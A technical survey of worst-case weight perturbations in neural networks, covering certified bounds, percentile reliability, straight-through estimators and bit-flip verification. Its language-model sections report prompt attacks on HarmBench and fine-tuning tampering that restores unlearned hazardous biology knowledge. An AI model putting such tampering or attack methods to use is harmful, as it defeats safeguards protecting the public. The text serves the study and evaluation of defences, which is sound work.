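Certification methods try to prove that no harmful perturbation exists, rather than searching for one. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) do this for one image at a time by calculating a lower bound on the image's margin over all perturbations in the box. If the bound is positive, every permitted perturbation leaves the image correctly classified. If it is negative, the image may still be safe, because the true worst-case margin may be higher than the bound.

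Suppose the errors are confined to one layer. The procedure is then:

1. Choose a bound ε. Each weighted sum in that layer can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs, which gives it an exact range from l to u.
2. Replace each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is already a straight line there and nothing is lost. If l is negative and u is positive, use

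$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(y)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l)$$

3. Carry these lines through the remaining layers. The result is a pair of linear functions of the perturbed weights for each class, one always below the class's logit and one always above it.
4. Find the lowest value of the true class's lower function in the box and the highest value of each rival's upper function. Both are easy because the functions are linear.
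5. If the true class still wins, ε is certified for this image. Repeat with larger and smaller values to find the largest ε that passes.

For errors in the last layer there are no ReLUs left to enclose, and the answer is exact. With a margin m and layer inputs hᵢ, the largest safe bound is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{m}{2\sum_i|h_i|}$$

With 10,000 inputs of size 1 and a margin of 20, this gives 0.001. That is half the 0.002 in the first example, where only the true class's logit could move.

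When the weights of several layers can change, an error in a later layer multiplies activations that are themselves uncertain. Weng and colleagues then combine their method with intervals. Suppose activation i lies within rᵢ of a central value cᵢ and cannot be negative. The weighted sum j in the next layer then lies within

$$r'_j=\sum_i |W_{ji}|\,r_i+\varepsilon\sum_i (c_i+r_i)$$

of its own central value. The first term is the uncertainty inherited from earlier layers, and the second comes from the new weight errors.

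#### Why the guarantees weaken with depth

Intervals don't record which quantities vary together. Suppose an activation h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the next layer makes two copies of it, and the margin is the first copy minus the second plus 0.1. The margin is always 0.1, but an interval calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.1 to 0.3, so it cannot certify the image. Linear bounds avoid this error because they express both copies in terms of the same weights, and the difference cancels.

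The first term of the formula also sums absolute values, which rules out cancellation. With 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, it multiplies the uncertainty by 10 at every layer. If the inherited errors were independent, they would mostly cancel and the typical error would not grow.

Linear bounds have their own slack, which comes from the gap between the two lines around each ReLU. When the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, the lines are half a unit apart, and later layers magnify the gap. Tests by Weng and colleagues on a ten-layer fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits show this effect. For each of the last four layers, they compared the certified bound with the size of a real attack, which changes the weights of one layer so that chosen images get chosen wrong labels while other images keep their labels.

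| Perturbed layer | Certified bound | Largest weight change in the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 170 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 1,800 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 21,000 |

At the last layer, the certificate is exact for each image, so the ninefold gap must come from the attack, which has to change more than one answer. Moving back three layers reduces the attack's size by less than half but the certified bound by a factor of about 4,000. Weng and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to looser bounds and partly to a real weakness of earlier layers, but the attack sizes suggest that looser bounds explain most of it. For layer 7, the certified bound is 15,000 times smaller than the 0.03 in the compute-in-memory papers, though the weights may have different scales.

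#### Combining a certificate with a search

A certificate for individual images also limits the damage over a dataset. If 60% of the images are certified at a bound, no permitted perturbation can bring accuracy below 60%. Together with the earlier inequality between individual and shared worst cases, this gives:

$$\text{certified share}\ \le\ \text{individual worst case}\ \le\ \text{shared worst case}\ \le\ \text{accuracy found by search}$$

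The certificate and the search are both good if the two ends are close. A wide gap could mean that either one is weak, or that the individual and shared worst cases differ. For the compute-in-memory networks, nobody seems to have published the left-hand figure at a bound of 0.03, so the accuracies from LWC have no matching guarantee.

#### Verification since 2025

Recent work has not closed this gap for continuous errors across a whole network. Roy and colleagues tried a certificate on two of their porous-rock networks, using polynomials to approximate the effect of the parameters and adding a guaranteed allowance for what the approximation leaves out. With every tolerance reduced to 0.5% of its normal size, the certified error was at most 1.09 times the highest error they had found. The ratio rose to 2.0 to 2.5 at 1% of normal size, 127 to 160 at 3%, and more than 600 million at full size.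 These ratios were for only 32 parameters. It is unclear from the experiment whether the networks are that non-linear or the allowance is too cautious.

*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) derives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks a prediction. The formula uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the weights change. According to the paper, the bounds of Tsai and colleagues are far less precise because they assume the worst possible change in each layer. Such a formula is quick to evaluate, but its usefulness for a deep network depends on how tight the Lipschitz constant is.

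More complete answers are possible when the list of possible errors is finite, which is a much smaller set than a box of continuous errors on every weight. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers networks with low-precision weights and an attacker who can flip a very small number of stored bits. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, first calculates which outputs the altered weights could produce, using bounds that cannot miss a possible output. The full method, which the paper describes as "sound, complete, and reasonably efficient", either proves that no such attack exists or identifies all the vulnerable weights.

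Wurm gives a theoretical reason not to expect a general solution. Besides the hardness of finding a harmful error, he proves that verifying a ReLU network whose parameters lie in a box is complete for the class ∀ℝ, the counterpart of ∃ℝ for statements that must hold for all real values. This is true even when the unsafe outputs are those on one side of a plane. He also writes that the verification literature considers robustness only to input perturbations, but Weng and colleagues published certificates for weight perturbations in 2020.

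### When the worst case is too unlikely to matter

Even if a search found the exact worst case, Yan and colleagues would object that its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Qin and colleagues add that such rare configurations are hard to use as a direct engineering target.

An engineer needs the probability that the errors form any pattern that breaks the specification, which can be far higher than the probability of the single worst pattern. In the example with 10,000 weights, a fifteenth of the largest possible drop in the logit is enough to change the answer. With independent errors, the probability of a drop at least that large is around 10⁻³⁰. The objection therefore still holds for independent errors, but the margin of safety depends on how much damage counts as failure.

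Roy and colleagues question whether probability applies at all, because a finished device sits at one fixed point in the box, which is unknown rather than random. If a manufacturer has promised that every device within tolerance will work, the promise covers the worst one too. This argument is more convincing for an alignment error, which may be the same across a whole batch of devices, than for separate errors in millions of memory cells.

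Yan and colleagues prefer to measure the k-th percentile of accuracy, the accuracy below which the worst k per cent of chips fall. In one of their examples, the 5th percentile is 46.23%, so one chip in twenty is less accurate than that.

A percentile estimated from the usual 300 random draws is imprecise. For k = 1, the estimate is the third-lowest accuracy, whose true rank could plausibly be anywhere between the 0.2nd and the 2.4th percentile (a 95% range). The lowest of the 300 accuracies is a more cautious choice. The chance that all 300 draws land above the 1st percentile is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the lowest value is at or below the 1st percentile with 95% confidence. Neither figure limits how low accuracy can fall in the remaining 1%, which is 10,000 chips in a production run of a million.

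Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning in the Wilks 95/95 limit. They run a simulation 59 times with random inputs and take the largest result, which exceeds the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Roy and colleagues applied this test to 39 heat-exchanger networks and also searched for the device with the largest error in predicted mean pressure. With a permitted error of 1%, 11 networks passed the Wilks test, and none of their 1,000 random devices had a larger error. For all 11, the search found a device within tolerance whose error exceeded 1%.

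## Language models and discrete weights

A classifier's score stops being differentiable at one point, where the highest logit becomes the answer. A language model's score has several such points. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token and adds it to the text before the next step. A grader then reads the finished text and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, write the score of a model with weights θ as

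$$S(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\bigl[O(f_\theta(x))\bigr]$$

where f_θ(x) is the text the model generates for the prompt x, and O is the grader.

If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), a small enough weight change usually leaves every choice the same, so the score does not change. If it draws tokens at random, the expected score varies smoothly with the weights, because it is the sum over all possible texts y of each text's probability p(y|x) times its grade O(y). Its gradient is the average of O(y)∇log p(y|x) over sampled texts. But estimating that average requires generating and grading many texts, and a question that the model passes in every sample gives almost no information about which weight change would make it fail.

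### The likelihood of chosen tokens

Searches therefore usually fix a target text y₁, …, y_T in advance and optimise its log-likelihood:

$$\ell(\Delta W)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\bigl(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};\ W+\Delta W\bigr)$$

The search takes the earlier tokens from the target, so it needs no sampling or grader, and one backward pass gives the gradient. A search for damaging perturbations can lower the likelihood of a correct answer or raise the likelihood of a wrong one.

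Suppose the question is 7 × 8, each candidate answer is a single token, and the search raises the likelihood of "54".

| | Probability of "56" | Probability of "54" | Log-likelihood of "54" | Greedy answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.90 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 56 | 1 |
| After a first change | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 56 | 1 |
| After a second change | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.73 | 54 | 0 |

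The first change raises the log-likelihood by 2.08 without changing the grade, while the second raises it by only 0.18 but turns a pass into a fail. A margin between the two tokens would track the grade better, but only at one position. In a longer target such as "The answer is 54", the search can improve its objective just as much by making the first three words more likely, which has no effect on the number.

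Lowering the likelihood of a correct text can also fail, because the model may give the same answer in other words. Chen and colleagues found that random weight changes often altered sentence structure while leaving the final answer correct.

### Flat scores and steep directions

Chen and colleagues added random Gaussian changes to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Its mathematics score stayed at exactly 0.84 and its general knowledge score at exactly 0.76 until the standard deviation of the changes exceeded 0.0015 per weight. Its coding score was less stable, falling from 0.88 to 0.45 at a standard deviation of 0.005 and to zero at 0.006. Earlier researchers had found a gradual decline. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the measure used, because the likelihood declines smoothly while the graded score stays flat and then collapses.

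They also looked for the worst direction, by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta+\alpha\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2=d$$

where L is the score turned upside down, d is the number of weights and α sets the distance. The solver was gradient descent that rescaled δ to the required length after every step. Since L is a graded score and has no useful gradient, the search presumably followed a likelihood. In all three models they plotted, every capability was already at its worst at the smallest distance on the graph. The experiment therefore shows that very damaging directions exist, but not how small a change would have been enough.

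This limit is on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation, so the result does not transfer to a per-weight tolerance. With 7 billion weights and α = 0.0005, a single weight could move by about 42 without exceeding the limit.

The same paper contains a certified bound, and it applies to the graded score directly. If the model runs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on its weights, its average score p becomes a smooth function of the weights, even when the grader returns only 0 or 1. For any weight change of Euclidean length r, the new average is at least

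$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Chen and colleagues establish p ≥ 0.9 at σ = 0.003 for Qwen2.5-7B on a test of refusing harmful requests. A change of length 0.003 then leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and one of length 0.006 leaves 0.24. The random noise itself has a length of about 250, so the guarantee against the worst direction covers a distance about 84,000 times shorter than the noise the model tolerates. That factor is √d, the same gap between random and coordinated errors as in the sum of 10,000 weights.

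*Beyond Autoregression* reports results only for random weight perturbations, measured on a cluster of 16 analogue chips. Diffusion language models, which refine many tokens together, withstood 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as the comparison models.

### Weight changes that protect

A bounded weight change can also be a defence. Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, look for a small change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful text, whatever the prompt:

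$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{x\in\mathcal X}\ -\log\sum_{k\in K} p_k(x;\theta+\delta)$$

K is a list of tokens associated with harmful answers, and p_k is the probability of token k. The loss rises from 1.61 to 3.91 when the total probability of the listed tokens falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The inner search looks for the prompt x with the lowest loss, which is the most dangerous prompt. The outer search then changes the weights to raise that loss.

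Prompts are discrete, so the inner search needs its own relaxation. The search replaces the token at each position with a mixture of all tokens, whose proportions are non-negative and add up to 1, and runs projected gradient descent on the proportions. Every real prompt is a special case of a mixture, so the lowest loss over mixtures is never above the lowest loss over real prompts. An exact solution to the relaxed problem would therefore err on the side of caution, but a gradient search may not find it.

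In the accuracy problem the weight change is the adversary, whereas here the prompt is the adversary and the weight change protects the model. A poor search also has different consequences. If the outer search stops early, the model gets real protection, but less than the bound allows. If the inner search misses the most dangerous prompt, the model looks safer than it is.

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche also tried two other formulations. One maximises the probability of refusal words for given prompts, within the same kind of bound. The other, their point-wise method, keeps a layer's output at least ε away from vectors that represent forbidden concepts and asks for the smallest weight change that achieves this. It thus fixes the outcome and minimises the change, and ε is now a distance between outputs, not a limit on weights. For one layer with weights θ and input h, and one forbidden vector c,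 let r = θh − c. If r is shorter than ε, the smallest change is

$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon-\|r\|}{\|h\|^2}\cdot\frac{r\,h^{T}}{\|r\|}$$

which pushes the output straight away from c until it is exactly ε away. With ‖h‖ = 5, ‖r‖ = 2 and ε = 3, the change has a length of only 0.2.

The tests covered three models with 2 to 8 billion weights. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the point-wise method cut the success rate of prompt attacks from 11% to 0% for Llama, from 30% to 5.9% for Mistral and from 22% to 2.5% for Gemma. On a second dataset, the rate for Llama fell from 60.5% to 5.5%, but two versions of a simple reminder added to the prompt lowered it to 3% and 2%. The success rate records only whether the model produced an exact word or sentence, so a rephrased answer would count as a failed attack. None of the results tables shows how well the models still do ordinary tasks.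 The text says that the max–min formulation barely improved on the unprotected model, but the table it cites has no column for that formulation. The paper therefore states the bounded problem clearly but gives weak evidence about how well it can be solved.

### Training against a bounded change

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. It often fails to last, because a little fine-tuning (more training on new examples) can bring the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this as a worst-case weight perturbation and train against it:

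$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten the target material, ℓ_r is low when it has kept everything else, and λ balances the two. The inner maximum is reached at the nearby weights that undo the most forgetting. The method approximates it using SAM's single step along the gradient, with ρ = 0.01.

The experiment used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The table gives one minus the model's accuracy, so higher values mean more of the knowledge stays hidden. NPO, the basic unlearning method, treats the material as a set of rejected answers and trains the model against it.

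| Fine-tuning after unlearning | NPO | NPO with random weight noise | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 20 examples, three passes | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Training against the harmful direction worked better than training against random noise, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only slightly lower with SAM (0.42) than without it (0.44). At ρ = 0.001 SAM gave little extra protection, and at ρ = 0.1 it interfered with the unlearning. Even the best version lost much of its effect after 60 examples. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes methods of this kind as largely empirical.

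### A norm bound and a step limit

The fine-tuning in that test did not have to stay within ρ. Suppose one Adam step moves each of 7 billion weights by the learning rate, taken here as 10⁻⁵ for illustration. The total change then has a length of about 0.84, or 84 times the bound used in training. SAM's benefit extends well beyond the ball it trained on, but the bound guarantees nothing about fine-tuning because fine-tuning can leave that ball.

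Tampering evaluations usually limit the number of training steps instead. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B produced by eight unlearning methods. They used five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks, which alter the model's weights or internal activations, and capped fine-tuning at 16 steps and 128 examples. The original model scored 0.70 on WMDP's biology questions, and the best version from each method scored 0.24 to 0.32. The strongest prompt attack raised these scores only to 0.27–0.39, while tampering raised them to 0.57–0.71 for seven of the methods. The eighth method's score stayed at 0.36, but its models struggled to write fluently.

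For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues therefore suggest tampering as a cautious test even for a model whose weights are never released. The better fine-tuning attack also did at least as well as private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute for 60 of the 65. All the models came from one original, so the pattern may differ for other models.

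A step limit and a norm bound define different feasible sets. A norm bound permits every set of weights within some distance of the original, whereas a step limit permits only those that a particular optimiser can reach from particular data. With sign steps of size η, a run of T steps stays within a box of half-width Tη but reaches almost none of it. Without a cap on η, the step limit does not restrict the size of the change. Results under the two constraints are therefore hard to compare unless a study reports the norm of the final change as well as the number of steps.

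*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which a released model meets a strict standard for having no information about a capability, yet one training step recovers that capability. It concludes that a guarantee of tamper resistance must also constrain the dynamics of the attack. *TamperBench* (2026) makes tests of tamper resistance easier to compare by putting attacks, defences and evaluation protocols into one framework that measures both harmfulness and usefulness.

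### Why rounding removes the gradient

Up to this point the weights could take any value. On digital hardware each weight is a stored integer times a step size. In the scheme that Zhang, Huang and colleagues, who built BFAVerifier, use for weights of Q bits,

$$\widehat W=\mathrm{round}(W/\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|W|}{2^{Q-1}-1}$$

and the network computes with Δ·Ŵ. If Δ is 0.1, weights of 0.32 and 0.34 both become 0.3, and the network behaves identically. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the gradient with respect to the rounded weight multiplied by that zero. Rounding therefore makes even a smooth surrogate flat.

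A straight-through estimator restores a slope by treating the derivative of rounding as 1. The search keeps a continuous copy of each weight, the latent weight. It runs the network with the rounded value, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the latent weight. In *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022), the derivative is 1 within the range the integers can represent and 0 outside it.

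Suppose a search minimises (w − 0.34)² on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, using a learning rate of 0.1. The latent weight starts at 0.32, so the stored weight is 0.3 and the slope there is −0.08. The latent weight rises by 0.008 per step, to 0.328, 0.336, 0.344 and then 0.352. The stored weight then jumps to 0.4, where the slope is 0.12, and the next step returns the latent weight to 0.340 and the stored weight to 0.3. The method is designed to let small steps accumulate like this, whereas rounding the latent weight after every step would erase them. But the stored weight will keep switching between 0.3 and 0.4, even though 0.3 is better, so the search should keep the best stored weights it has scored rather than the last.

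*AdaSTE* (Le, Høier and colleagues) traces the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. It also partly justifies the estimator by noting that mirror descent, an established method, likewise computes the gradient at a transformed weight and applies it to the untransformed one. Another option for weights restricted to −1 and 1 is to replace the jump with tanh(v/τ), where v is the latent weight, and shrink τ during the search. This has the same weakness as a steep sigmoid, because the slopes vanish as the approximation improves.

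More elaborate gradient estimators may offer little advantage over the plain straight-through estimator. Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues (2024), in *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise*, prove that a large class of them trains networks in almost the same way as the plain version, after adjustments to the learning rate and starting weights. With Adam, these adjustments are unnecessary. *StableQAT* (2026), however, reports that the plain version gives biased and unstable updates when weights have very few bits. Both results concern training, whereas a search for damaging perturbations takes far fewer steps, some of them large compared with the grid spacing, so neither result settles which estimator would work best for the search.

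### Rounding, repairing and rescoring

The alternative is to solve the continuous problem first and convert the answer:

1. Round each perturbed weight to the nearest value the hardware can store.
2. Repair any weight that now breaks the bound. With a step size of 0.1, an original weight of 0.3 and a bound of 0.17, a continuous answer of 0.47 rounds to 0.5, which is too far away. The nearest permitted value is 0.4.
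3. Measure accuracy again with the stored integers. For a language model, generate the text and grade it.
4. Try moving individual weights to neighbouring grid values, and keep any move that lowers the score.

Rescoring is essential because rounding alone can change accuracy greatly. In an experiment by Nagel and colleagues, ResNet-18's accuracy was 63% with one choice of rounding and 0.1% with another. Rounding can also erase the perturbation. If every weight starts on the grid and moves by less than half a step, rounding to the nearest grid point restores the original weights. If the bound is smaller than one step, the original network is the only permitted one on the grid.

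For a single weighted sum with a separate limit on each weight, the exact discrete worst case is found by moving each weight in the harmful direction to the last grid value within its limit. With several layers, or a cap on how many weights may change, converting the relaxed solution to grid values may give a result far from the discrete worst case.

### Sets of flipped bits

When memory errors flip stored bits, the size of the change depends on which bit flips. Most hardware stores signed integers in two's complement, where bits v_Q, …, v₁ represent

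$$\widehat W=-2^{Q-1}v_Q+\sum_{q=1}^{Q-1}2^{q-1}v_q$$

In an example by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, a 4-bit weight of −1 is stored as 1111. Flipping one bit gives 7, −5, −3 or −2, so the only possible changes are +8, −4, −2 and −1, and each bit can move the weight in just one direction.

If b is the string of all stored bits and b′ the string after the errors, the natural feasible set is

$$\Bigl\{\,b'\in\{0,1\}^{NQ}:\ \sum_j |b'_j-b_j|\le k\Bigr\}$$

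for N weights and at most k flips. The sum is the Hamming distance, the number of positions where the strings differ. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models with 8-bit weights, measures errors this way. Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead allow changes to at most m parameters, with at most n flipped bits in each.

A limit on flips permits a few errors of any size, unlike a small box, which permits small errors in every weight at once. For an 8-bit weight with a maximum of 127, a bound of 3% of full scale is 3.8 steps, so it allows errors only in the two lowest bits. Flipping the top bit moves the weight by 128 steps, more than 30 times that bound.

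Because the set is finite, a computer can in principle test all of it. LeNet's 60,000 weights at 8 bits give 480,000 single flips, which would take three days to test at 0.54 seconds each. Testing all 115 billion pairs of flips would take nearly 2,000 years. BFAVerifier's first stage, which bounds the effect of many flips together, was up to 30 times faster than analysing each altered network separately. The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, which are far smaller than an 8-billion-weight language model with 64 billion possible single flips at 8 bits. That count excludes flips in the stored step sizes. *Rotated Robustness* notes that an error in one step size changes a whole group of weights at once.
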